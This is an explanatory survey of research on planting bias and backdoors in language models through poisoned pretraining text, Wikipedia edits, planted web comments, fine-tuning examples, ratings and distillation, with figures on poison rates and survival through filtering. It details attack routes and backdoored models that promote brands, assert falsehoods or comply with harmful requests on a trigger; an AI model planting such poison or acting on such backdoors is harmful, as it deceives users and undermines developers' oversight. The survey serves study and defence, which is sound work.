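# Attacker-induced bias across the answers of a widely used language model

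## What it means for an attacker to bias a whole model

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that companies have adapted for conversation. An attacker biases such a model by changing its training text, or the text it receives before it answers, so that its answers favour a product, party or claim the attacker has chosen. Users use the assistant as usual and may never notice the bias.

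Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained language models from scratch on web text mixed with a small quantity of invented conversations. In some of these, a user asked whether HP or Epson made more reliable printers, and the reply always favoured HP. The researchers then asked one of the models, which had not yet been adapted for conversation, whether Epson printers were more suitable for high-volume printing. It replied that Epson printers were capable but recommended HP, citing a wider range of printers. Any customer might ask that question, and the answer could pass for impartial advice.

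Poisoning is placing text or ratings in a model's training data to change its behaviour. In the printer case, the result is a global bias, which slants the answers for any user who asks an affected question, without needing a secret trigger.

### How an assistant is made and run

Developers train an assistant on text in two stages, and each time someone uses it, it receives more text from its operator and often from the web. Each of these sources of text is an entry point, where an attacker can influence the model by supplying some of the text.

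In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, mostly from the web. It picks up language and general knowledge but follows instructions poorly. Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, post on Reddit or put whatever they like on a website. Developers collect trillions of tokens of such text, far more than people could check by hand.

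Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers train it on a much smaller set of example prompts with good replies, which is called instruction tuning, and usually adjust it further with ratings that mark one reply as better than another. They often get the examples from outside. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain in which developers buy examples from vendors, who hire contractors or crowdworkers, sometimes thousands of people working remotely with little supervision. Some developers also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, so the second model also learns any bias in the first model's answers.

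The poison rate is the fraction of training tokens or examples that the attacker supplied. Pretraining uses so much more data than instruction tuning that the same rate can mean far more work for the attacker. Zhang and colleagues pretrained on 100 billion tokens, so their rate of 0.1% meant 100 million tokens of planted text. In one instruction-tuning attack by Chaudhari and colleagues, a rate of 0.25% meant 25 example answers out of 10,000.

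Once the model is in service, an attacker can also bias it through the system prompt or through retrieval. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation, such as what tone to use or which subjects to avoid. Users normally do not see it. In retrieval, the system fetches web pages or documents for the model to read when it answers, so an outsider who writes a page that the system fetches can influence that answer. Neither route changes the model's weights, the numerical settings that training produces. A slanted system prompt therefore takes effect at once and stops when the operator removes it, whereas poison from pretraining can stay in the model through everything developers do to it afterwards. The customer with the printer question cannot tell which of these entry points produced the advice.

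### Bias as a difference from a clean baseline

A model that recommends HP in most of its answers may not have been attacked. Skewed data, raters' tastes and design choices also produce bias, so a lopsided result alone is weak evidence of an attack. To isolate the change an attacker caused, we have to compare the model with the same model without the attacker's influence, or with the nearest available substitute.

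Take a set Q of n different questions. Give every answer a score s between 0 and 1 for how far it leans towards the attacker's aim: 1 if it recommends HP, say, 0 if it recommends Epson, and 0.5 if it favours neither. Because a model can answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, let s for each question be the average over repeated answers. The bias on Q is then

**B(Q) = (1/n) × Σ [ s(altered model, q) − s(clean model, q) ]**

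where the sum runs over every question q in Q. A value of 0.02 means that the altered model leans towards HP by two percentage points more than the clean one, on average.

The scoring rule depends on what the attacker wants. Zhang and colleagues used two prepared replies, one for each brand, and counted a success when the model gave a higher probability to the reply for the attacker's brand. Chaudhari and colleagues invented a company called Gibble and counted the answers that promoted it to users who had not asked about it. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of such measures, the attack success rate, which averages a success score between 0 and 1 over the test inputs and describes only the poisoned model.

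The omission is harmless for Gibble because the clean models never promoted the company, so there was nothing to subtract. It matters for real brands, which a clean model may already favor. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested models on three pairs of competitors, including Boeing and Airbus. After instruction tuning, their largest clean model, which at 1.3 billion parameters is small by commercial standards, already scored 51.3% for preferring the chosen brand. The model with the highest poison rate scored 54.0%. The bias is the gap between the two scores, which they report as 2.6 points, not the poisoned model's four-point difference from an even split.

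An average can still leave out a lot. For example, a test might put 100 shopping questions, four of them about printers, to two models that an attacker has altered to favour the same client.

| | Questions with a tilt | Tilt on each of them | Average over all 100 | Average over the 4 printer questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 (printers only) | 0.50 | 4 × 0.50 ÷ 100 = 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 100 | 0.02 | 100 × 0.02 ÷ 100 = 0.02 | 0.02 |

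The two models have the same bias over the full test. Model A gives heavily steered advice about printers but the same advice as the clean model about kettles. Model B tilts every answer slightly. The breadth of a bias is the share of distinct questions on which it appears, which is 4% for Model A and 100% for Model B.

Measured bias depends as much on the choice of questions as on the formula. A tester who left out printers would find no bias in Model A, while one who asked only about printers would find 25 times as much in Model A as in Model B. A bias figure therefore means little without its question set. An average can also hide bias because shifts in opposite directions cancel, and a two-point tilt is hard to distinguish from chance without many answers.

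### Users reached and questions touched

The breadth of a bias is the range of subjects it affects, which is easily confused with the number of users it reaches. Zhang and colleagues say their printer attack changes the model "globally", meaning that it can affect any user who asks about the comparison, but the attack covers only that narrow subject.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the prompt. It can affect the answers to almost every question but reach almost no users. In one attack by Zhang and colleagues, the trigger was a string of characters that made some of their models answer up to 100% of requests with gibberish, whatever the topic. The models behaved like models without a backdoor when the string was absent. Hardly any ordinary user would type the string by accident, but the attack could reach more people if the attacker can slip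 the string into documents that their assistants read.

Belief manipulation is poisoning that makes a model favour one entity over another or assert a falsehood the attacker has chosen. It affects everyone who raises the subject but doesn't change answers on other subjects. For example, a model poisoned to favour one of HP and Epson over the other is biased only when users ask about those companies. A bias across unrelated topics also reaches many users, but it affects more of the answers they get.

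*Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, July 2021) introduced the idea of biasing a language model while keeping its output acceptable, under the name model spinning. Earlier backdoors made a model produce wrong output, such as a false label or a mistranslated word. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov noticed that a news article has many acceptable summaries, some more positive than others, and that an attacker could push a model towards the positive ones whenever a chosen name appeared. Comparisons and recommendations are good places to hide a bias for the same reason, whereas a model biased on a question with only one right answer has to get it wrong.

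Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attached a ready-made sentiment classifier to a summarising model during training. The summariser assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary at each position in a summary. They fed the classifier a weighted blend of all those words instead of a single chosen word, so that training could use the classifier's output to correct the summariser's probabilities. The training rewarded accurate summaries throughout, positive summaries when the trigger was present, and no added positivity when it was absent.

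*Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) gave fuller results later that year. The classifier rated 41.2% of the original model's summaries positive. It rated 65.3% of the altered model's summaries positive when the article contained the trigger word and 40.3% when it did not. With "Mercedes" as the trigger, the share rose to 70.1%. On articles with the trigger, ROUGE-1, a standard measure of single-word overlap with a human-written summary, fell only from 41.7 to 40.2.

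Accuracy in this sense is a modest claim because, as they acknowledge, ROUGE does not measure truthfulness. In one example from their first paper, the altered model twice summarised an article about Michelin buying a tyre-fitting business. It wrote that the price was undisclosed when the trigger was absent, and that it was £1.5bn when the trigger was present.

Model spinning is a backdoor because the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger. But the trigger is a name that ordinary people write every day, so the attacker doesn't need to alter anyone's prompt, and in practice the attack is closer to belief manipulation than to the gibberish attack. Researchers have not agreed on terms for such cases. Fendley and colleagues use "identity trigger" when the attacker leaves the user's input unchanged, while *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also treats a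 planted slant on certain topics as a backdoor. Whether ordinary users set off the behaviour is a better guide to the harm than what the attack is called.

Most poisoning attacks in the 65 papers that Fendley and colleagues reviewed introduce a trigger. Most of the trigger-free experiments described above show a bias that reaches every user, but only on a narrow set of questions. This narrowness is partly a result of how the experiments were designed. Zhang and Graf, with their colleagues, tested for the planted preference with new questions about the same pairs of competitors, so their results show how well it took hold on those pairs but little about whether it spread beyond them.

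Broad bias is possible, but the evidence for it is more limited. Chaudhari and colleagues tested whether bias spread across tasks in models distilled from poisoned ones. When they aimed the attack at summaries of product reviews, adverts for Gibble appeared in 76.9% of answers on that task and in none on others. When they varied the tasks in the poisoned examples, the adverts appeared in 33.4% of answers on tasks the models had never trained on. Fendley and colleagues report a 2024 study by Chen and others in which 100 to 500 politically slanted answers were enough to produce a lean that went beyond the training examples.

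### Who attacks, and what they can reach

The most obvious motive is money. Zhang and colleagues note that individuals and companies could profit if chatbots recommend their products, and that others may want to shift public opinion by spreading misinformation. Graf and colleagues model their attacker on someone who runs a network of automated social media accounts and posts through public comment forms so that programs collecting training text will pick up the posts. This attacker has ordinary web access and some free software, and cannot know which pages a developer will use. A state agency, a marketing firm or a group of activists could all work this way, though with very different budgets.

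Insiders need less poisoned data. A contractor who writes example answers can slip a slant into a few dozen of them and, if challenged, defend each as a matter of style; Chaudhari and colleagues build their attack on this assumption. An employee who can edit the system prompt needs no training data at all. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* considers the most extreme case, in which the company that builds the model attacks its own users for ideological reasons. That company controls all of the training and can use any poison rate. It may also hold the only clean copy of the model, which would leave outsiders without a proper baseline.

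Suppliers fall between these groups. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov warned of "propaganda-as-a-service", in which an attacker makes slanted models to order, then either publishes their output or passes the models, or data made with them, to unsuspecting developers. In their test of poisoned data, the share of positive summaries from the victim's model rose by 12.5 points when the trigger was present. This took a lot of poison, with slanted summaries making up more than a quarter of the enlarged training set. When the victim instead further trained a slanted summariser on clean data, 3.6 points of the slant remained.

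The attack surface is the set of entry points open to an attacker. Advertisers can place their own words on other people's web pages, but Graf and colleagues found that these adverts do not appear in the plain text that developers extract from the pages for training data. Adverts are therefore not part of the attack surface.

Exposure is the number of answers, users and products that a bias reaches once it is in the model. It depends on how many people use the model and how often they ask the affected questions, and it can be large even when the attack surface is small. If only two employees can edit the system prompt of a popular assistant, almost nobody can attack it that way, yet a single edit reaches every conversation. An unused research model trained on pages anyone could edit has a large attack surface but no exposure. A remedy for one may not affect the other. Stricter moderation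 of comment forms reduces the attack surface but does nothing about a bias already in a model, and withdrawing a biased product ends its exposure without making the comment forms more secure.

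## Bias planted in the web text a model learns from

The public web is the entry point open to the most people, but a planted passage has to get through three steps to bias a model. A crawler, a program that collects web pages, has to reach the page containing it. The developer's software, which discards most of what the crawler collects, has to keep the passage. The model then has to learn enough from the passage for the effect to outlast post-training. Researchers have measured these steps separately, mostly on small open models.

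### Edits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia is an obvious target because anyone can edit it and nearly every developer trains on it. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that false text can still reach models because datasets draw on twice-monthly snapshots of the whole encyclopedia rather than the live site. If Wikipedia takes a snapshot while an article contains a false sentence, the sentence stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it from the live article an hour later.

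Carlini and colleagues used Wikipedia's edit history from January 2021 to June 2022 to estimate how often this could happen. Roughly a third of reversions came more than an hour after the edit they undid. From this and the snapshots' regular schedule, they calculated that an attacker could get altered text into the snapshot versions of 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

They calculated the 6.5% without making any edits themselves. The figure ignores Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive IP addresses, which they expected to keep a real attacker well below that level. But it also allows only one attempt per article, and an attacker targeting a few particular articles could keep trying. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

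Smaller editions of Wikipedia are often easier to alter. Carlini and colleagues examined 35 languages besides English, and in 22 of them an attacker could alter a larger share of the edition than in English. The median share was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Training sets in languages with smaller editions also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, because there is less other text to collect.

How much this affects a model depends on how much of its training text comes from Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018, but 1.5% of the Pile, an open dataset from 2020. Altering 6.5% of the articles would therefore have affected about 5% of BERT's training text and about 0.1% of the Pile.

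Zhang and colleagues made the same calculation for the pretraining data of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They gave Wikipedia's share as 4.3%, multiplied it by 6.5%, and concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the dataset through Wikipedia alone. They used this figure to argue that the 0.1% poison rate in their experiments was practical.

The 4.3% is probably a slip. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, describe the dataset in question, and their table lists 4.3 *billion* tokens from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks, out of 3,059 billion. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), in *OLMo*, count tokens differently and list 3.7 billion out of 2,668 billion. Both tables put Wikipedia's share at about 0.14%, which gives a much smaller result:

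**0.14% × 6.5% ≈ 0.009%**

That is about 30 times lower than 0.27%. It is also an overestimate, because the 6.5% counts altered articles and a planted sentence is only a small part of an article. Zhang and colleagues point out that copies of articles elsewhere on the web would raise the share, and that developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training. Together, those two effects would have to raise the share about thirtyfold to reach 0.27%. Wikipedia alone is therefore unlikely to supply a poison rate of 0.1% in a dataset like this one, though it might supply 0.001%.

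### Comments on other people's pages

The owner of a large site, such as a state broadcaster, can publish whatever it likes there. Most other people have to post on someone else's page, which comment sections let them do. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment planted on a web page ends up in a training set.

They started from 181,857 pages in a late-2025 crawl by Common Crawl, a free public archive that supplies most of the text in open pretraining datasets. They replaced the real comments in saved copies of the pages with planted questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words, and posted nothing on live sites. They then ran the copies through the same kind of processing the Allen Institute used for Dolma 3, a successor to the dataset above. Each step removed some of the pages or comments.

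| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment is still there once software has reduced the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| The page passes an English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes a quality filter | 47.1% |

The last three steps together let through 28.8% × 40.4% × 47.1% ≈ 5.5% of the pages. The chance of getting through the whole process is therefore

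**0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%**

which is about one crawled page in 740. (The introduction to the paper gives 0.15%.) Graf and colleagues compare this with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. By their reckoning, comments could affect about twice as many documents as the entire encyclopedia.

This estimate is an upper limit because it assumes an attacker comments on every page in the crawl that has a comment section. An attacker who commented on a hundredth of those pages would get text into about 0.0013% of the crawl. The estimate also assumes that all of those pages are open to the attacker, but a separate count by Graf and colleagues found that only about 23% of such pages accepted comments from people without an account. If the later steps treat these open pages like any others, the pages account for roughly 0.03%, which is less than Wikipedia's share.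 Requiring an account slows down an automated poster but doesn't necessarily stop one.

The comparison with Wikipedia also involves different quantities. The 0.13% is a share of the pages the crawler collected. The filters then discard most of those pages, so the surviving comments would appear in more than 0.13% of the documents that remain. But the poison rate counts tokens, and it is much lower than the share of documents affected because a comment is a small part of its page. The planted text is 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the average document in the original Dolma has about 700 tokens.

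The filters did little to single out the planted text. Pages with planted comments passed the filtering stage 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments, a difference Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. They also had a language model reword the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve the pass rate. The filters score each page as a whole, so whether a comment gets through seems to depend mainly on the rest of the page.

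Advertisements drop out at the second step because of the way web pages load them. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots in the archived pages and found no text adverts. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, which a visitor's browser fills when it loads the page. Common Crawl saves pages without filling them. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, but everything the researchers inspected was automatic link suggestions from Google or stray computer code, and none of it came from an advertiser. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the adverts appeared, but inside sealed frames whose contents do not become part of the page's own text.

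Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects planted text. A claim that one company is better than another survived in 65.3% of the documents, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the claim. Random characters of the kind used in gibberish backdoors survived in only 1.2%. Rewriting therefore removes strange-looking text much more reliably than it removes planted opinions.

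All of these figures come from one open set of processing tools. Commercial developers may run their own crawlers and apply different filters, and a developer that removed comment sections before training would keep out most planted comments. Many sites also block automated posting in ways that can't be seen in a saved copy of the page. The 0.13% figure shows that planted comments are a plausible route into datasets built like Dolma 3, but it doesn't measure how many are in any commercial model's training data.

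### What planted text does to a model's preferences

To find out how planted text affects a model, researchers have to add it to the training data themselves and train a model from scratch. Zhang and colleagues did this with 50 comparisons between competing products and 50 factual comparisons. For the factual ones, they always planted the wrong answer, for example that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant or that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. They generated 50 questions for each comparison, used 40 in the planted conversations and kept 10 for testing.

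The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of a full OLMo training run, with a poison rate of 0.1%. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first with instruction tuning and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the replies that raters preferred.

The planted preferences survived both steps. On the held-out questions, the poisoned models favoured the planted option more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. The paper gives no exact values for these increases, but its chart ends at 25 percentage points, so they are no larger than about 25 points. When the researchers asked a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model, after all its post-training, whether Texas is larger than California, it replied that Texas is slightly smaller,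 though Texas is much larger. It also gave invented areas in square miles for both states, which made the false answer look well researched.

Graf and colleagues repeated the design with smaller models and reported the numbers in full. They used three of the product pairs (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna) and wrote 60 questions and answers for each, keeping 20 for testing. They trained models of five sizes at three poison rates and measured each model before and after instruction tuning on clean data. The table gives the rise in preference for the favoured company at a 0.1% poison rate, in percentage points above a clean model of the same size.

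| Parameters | Rise before instruction tuning | Rise after instruction tuning | Share of the rise that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The planted text biased every model by about the same amount before tuning, but after tuning the smallest model kept two fifths of the effect and the two largest kept very little.

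Raising the poisoning rate a hundredfold had no clear effect on the preference that remained after tuning. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% produced rises of 11.2, 18.7 and 19.0 points before tuning. Saturation probably explains why the last tenfold increase made almost no difference. The model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so at the highest rate each of the 40 planted texts would have appeared roughly 26,000 times. After tuning, the rises were 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points.

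Differences this small are hard to interpret. Each score averages over 60 held-out questions, and Graf and colleagues report no error bars. A rise of 2.6 points amounts to the answers to one or two questions changing sides. Still, all 15 of the averages they report after tuning, for five sizes and three rates, lean towards the favoured company, which is unlikely to be chance alone. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the three rates at each size share one clean baseline, so an unusually low score from that model would exaggerate all three rises.

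The effect also depends on the style of the planted text. The figures above come from text formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. Graf and colleagues also tried plainer text without labels, closer to what a person might write in a comment. Before tuning, it worked almost as well, raising the largest model's preference by 18.2 points. After tuning, it had no detectable effect, with that model's preference 0.3 points below the clean baseline.

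Both teams tested the models on pairs of prepared answers, which forces a choice. An assistant that writes its own reply can say that both companies make good aircraft, so a rise of a few points on this test doesn't necessarily mean a few more recommendations per hundred answers.

### Why post-training weakens a planted preference

Graf and colleagues report the decline but do not establish its cause. The simplest of several plausible explanations is that later training on clean text weakens what the model learned earlier. Instruction tuning changes the same weights that pretraining set, and nothing in the clean examples reinforces the planted preference.

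An experiment with a different sort of poison supports this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) taught a partly trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they continued training the model on clean web text alone, without any instruction tuning. The backdoor gradually became less reliable, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training.

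Part of the decline may also come from a change in the test. Graf and colleagues tested each untuned model with questions laid out exactly like the poison it had trained on, but tested the tuned models in the standard chat layout, which none of the poison used. The preference may remain but show up less readily when the question looks different. The change in layout can't explain the whole decline, because in the smallest model the unlabelled text left the largest rise after tuning, at 9.0 points.

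Why larger models lose more is less clear. All five sizes went through the same tuning, but larger models generally learn more from each example, so the clean examples may have changed them more. This explanation would fit the results, but nobody has tested it.

Zhang and colleagues' results fit this pattern less well. Their planted preferences lasted through instruction tuning and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear relation to model size. Their planted conversations imitated the chat layouts of five existing assistants, so the poison may have looked more like the conversations in post-training. They also used different post-training data. Either difference could explain why more of the preference survived, but the two studies differ too much to tell which.

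Frontier models, the most capable commercial systems, are far larger than any of these models and go through much more post-training. If clean training weakens a planted preference, more of it should weaken the preference further. Many developers have also added a stage that neither experiment included. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a recent model from the Allen Institute, describes "midtraining" on 100 billion selected tokens between pretraining and post-training. This could dilute poison from pretraining. However, about 27 billion of those tokens came from web pages, so planted text could also enter during midtraining, closer to the end of training.

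Some of the effect may last through post-training. Post-training examples cover a tiny fraction of the subjects in pretraining, and most will never mention the planted comparison, so they won't directly contradict it. Larger models may also pick up rare text more easily. At a poison rate of 0.001%, the rise before tuning was 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. This comparison favours the largest model, because it trained on 20 times as much text and therefore 20 times as much poison.

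Post-training would therefore probably weaken a planted preference in a frontier model, but the experiments don't show by how much. The trend is uneven even within the range of model sizes that Graf and colleagues tested, since the 709-million-parameter model kept less of the effect than the 1.3-billion-parameter one, so extending it to models hundreds of times larger would be guesswork.

### The 250-document result

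Souly and colleagues found that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a backdoor, however much clean text surrounded them. The poison rate may therefore be the wrong way to measure an attacker's task. Reaching a rate of 0.1% in a dataset of 10 trillion tokens would take 10 billion planted tokens, but bigger models are not safer from at least this kind of attack.

The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models proportionally more text, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much as the smallest. Through each model's training text, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. Each document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then hundreds of random tokens. They wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

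The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. Souly and colleagues judged success by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of 50 as a clear sign of damage. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text.

The earlier gibberish experiments agree with this fairly well. Zhang and colleagues' version of the attack still clearly worked when they lowered the poison rate to 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, or one million tokens. They did not claim clear success at the next lower rate, which is 100,000 tokens. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 420,000 tokens were enough, but 168,000 were too few.

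The same held for other triggered behaviours. In the language-switching experiment, success depended on the number of planted examples in the training data, even as their rate varied from 0.1% to 5%. When Souly and colleagues tuned a finished assistant to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They suspect that success depends on how many separate training steps include planted examples, because packing more of them into each step made the poisoning less efficient.

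All of these attacks use a trigger. The attacker chooses a string that appears almost nowhere else, so the planted documents are practically everything the model learns about it. More clean text doesn't change this, because the new text doesn't contain the trigger either. These attacks therefore don't show that 250 web pages could make any model recommend HP printers, which other web text also discusses.

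A global bias concerns subjects that other people already write about. Suppose a dataset contains 5,000 pages that compare HP with Epson. An attacker who adds 250 pages has written about 5% of the training text on that comparison. If the developer collects ten times as much text of the same kind, there will be 50,000 such pages and the attacker's share will fall to 0.5%. On this reasoning, the attacker's share of the text on a subject matters more than the number of planted documents, and a larger dataset offers some protection. None of these experiments held the number of planted preferences fixed while adding clean text, so none tests this directly.

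The figures from Graf and colleagues do allow a rough comparison. At their lowest poison rate, the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 520,000 planted tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents that reliably turned triggered answers into gibberish. The planted text, all about a single pair of companies, raised the model's preference by 11.2 points before instruction tuning but only 2.3 points after it, when the model was ready for use.

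Souly and colleagues did not show that their backdoors would reach users. They measured the gibberish attack before any post-training and say they did not assess whether it would last through realistic post-training. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the gibberish backdoor did last through post-training, but the backdoor for harmful requests made no measurable difference to the safety of the finished models. Anthropic, which makes Claude and is one of the organisations behind the 250-document study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour.

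The 250-document figure is also hard to combine with the estimate for comments. Graf and colleagues calculate that, at a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents in a training set. But the documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens, and a planted comment has about 50. If the total quantity of text is what matters, matching those documents would take about 8,400 surviving comments and more than six million attempts. The random tokens used in that attack also rarely survive when a developer has web pages rewritten before training. The attack is therefore poorly suited to planted comments, and it is unknown how many documents an attacker would need to plant an opinion.

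According to Anthropic, the hard part for attackers is getting any chosen text into the training set at all. Writing a few hundred documents is not difficult, and an attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could simply make that page longer.

The small number could still matter for subjects that the clean data barely covers. A new company, an obscure medicine or a local official may appear on only a handful of pages, and an attacker who writes a few hundred more would control most of the model's training text about them. In that respect the name would work rather like a trigger. Graf and colleagues raise a similar concern about languages with little text online, where a campaign of a given size makes up more of the total. Such a bias would still be narrow, and a broad one would need enough planted text for each subject, unless the bias spread to other subjects by itself.

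Later work has moved from planted opinions to backdoors. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) examines whether planted web text can make an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, take an action the attacker chose, even after all its later training. No published experiment appears to have tested a planted preference in a model with more than 7 billion parameters.

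## Bias planted through example answers, user ratings and copied outputs

Outsiders find it harder to get text into post-training data than onto the web, but an attacker who manages it needs far less text. The pretraining experiments at a poison rate of 0.1% used up to 100 million planted tokens. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) used ten example answers, or about 3,000 tokens, to change what open models wrote.

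Post-training data strongly affects a model partly because it teaches the model how to answer people. A planted example therefore resembles the conversations the attacker wants to influence. The example also comes late in training, so there is less clean training left to weaken its effect.

Contractors and vendors who write example answers can alter the training data directly. Anyone can publish a dataset or a set of trained weights on a sharing site such as Hugging Face, where a developer may download it without checking. Users can influence the data when a developer trains on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and whoever controls one model can influence others trained on its outputs. The number of people affected varies a great deal between these routes. A poisoned public dataset might affect only the customers of one small firm, while votes on a leading assistant could affect everyone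 who uses it.

### Example answers

In 2023, Wan, Wallace and colleagues showed that about 100 poisoned examples could corrupt a model during instruction tuning. Chaudhari and colleagues describe the attack as a backdoor that made models misclassify text containing a chosen phrase, for example by labeling praise as criticism. More recent experiments use newer models, often need no trigger phrase, and measure what the models write in ordinary answers.

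Sun and colleagues tested 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned, or further trained, each finished model on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks and ten poisoned examples of another task, such as writing a poem from a title. The poisoned poems mentioned a particular year, animal, place or person, just as an advertiser might want poems to mention a brand. They then gave each model 500 new titles and counted the poems that contained the planted item.

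Eleven of the 12 models exceeded 70% in the most vulnerable of their 16 settings, and the highest rate was 91.5%. An attacker who couldn't try all 16 would usually do worse. The average over all settings was 38.8% for poems, and 22.0% and 12.3% for two story-writing tasks. The rates also count every poem that contains the planted item, without subtracting how often a clean model would mention it. That probably matters little for "Guatemala", but more for "birds", another planted item, because birds turn up in many poems anyway.

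The design of the poisoned examples mattered more than the size of the model. Mentioning the item five times in each example instead of once roughly doubled the success rate. Longer pieces were harder to bias. When each example mentioned a fixed item once, the success rate fell from 33.7% at 100 words to 11.4% at 1,000 words. Models could also learn a general rule from the examples. In one setting, the ten examples contained seven different years, but the models used 39 different years on average, and 82% of the years they wrote were not in the examples.

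The bias rarely spread beyond its task. On other tasks, the planted item appeared in 0.47% of answers on average and in at most 6.6% for any model and setting. The bias is global, since it can affect anyone who asks for a poem, but it has little breadth.

The training method made a large difference. Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small add-on, or adapter. If W₀ is one of the model's tables of weights, the tuned model uses

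**W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA**

where B and A are two narrow tables, the rank r sets how narrow they are, and α controls the strength of the change. A table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights contains 16 million numbers, whereas an adapter of rank 8 for it contains only 64,000.

When Sun and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the average success rate was 4.7%, compared with 43.1% for LoRA. They suggest that full training dilutes the poison, but they also made each training adjustment ten times smaller, which may explain part of the gap. Full training doesn't reliably prevent the attack. Chaudhari and colleagues trained all the weights of a poisoned model with 9 billion parameters, which then set 76.0% of its children's poems in the United States without any cue, compared with 0.2% for the clean model.

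Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, planted a political bias in commercial models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train their own copies. They used 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were hostile answers about Joe Biden. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum bias score on new questions about him. The attack affects only the customer's copy, so it would reach users of that customer's product but not everyone on ChatGPT. All the test questions were about Biden, so the result doesn't show whether answers about other politicians changed.

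Larger models don't appear to be safer at this stage. Bowen and colleagues tested eight open model families and found that in most of them, larger models learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more readily, although Gemma-2 showed the opposite trend. Sun and colleagues found no significant relationship between model size and attack success.

### Ratings and votes

The ratings used in post-training may compare two replies or record a user's vote on a single one.

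Fu, Sharma and colleagues (*POISONBENCH*, 2025) poisoned 3% of the pairs in a public set of ratings. They edited the preferred replies to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and added a trigger phrase to the user's message. They trained 22 open models on the poisoned set. When the trigger was present, these models mentioned the planted subject more often than clean models did. Averaged over the four subjects, the increase ranged from 0.7 to 81.9 percentage points, depending on the model.

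This is a backdoor, and most of the models behaved almost normally without the trigger. But in a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the rate of Starbucks mentions shifted by 16 points even without the trigger. A backdoor that is poorly confined to its trigger can therefore also produce a global bias.

Fu and colleagues found that each extra percentage point of poison multiplied the rate of mentions instead of adding a fixed amount. Their fitted curves suggest that a tiny quantity of poison has little effect, although they conclude that it can change a model dramatically. For Llama 3 8B, the curve puts mentions of Tesla at about 0.25% of answers when the poison rate is 1% and about 4.5% when it is 3%.

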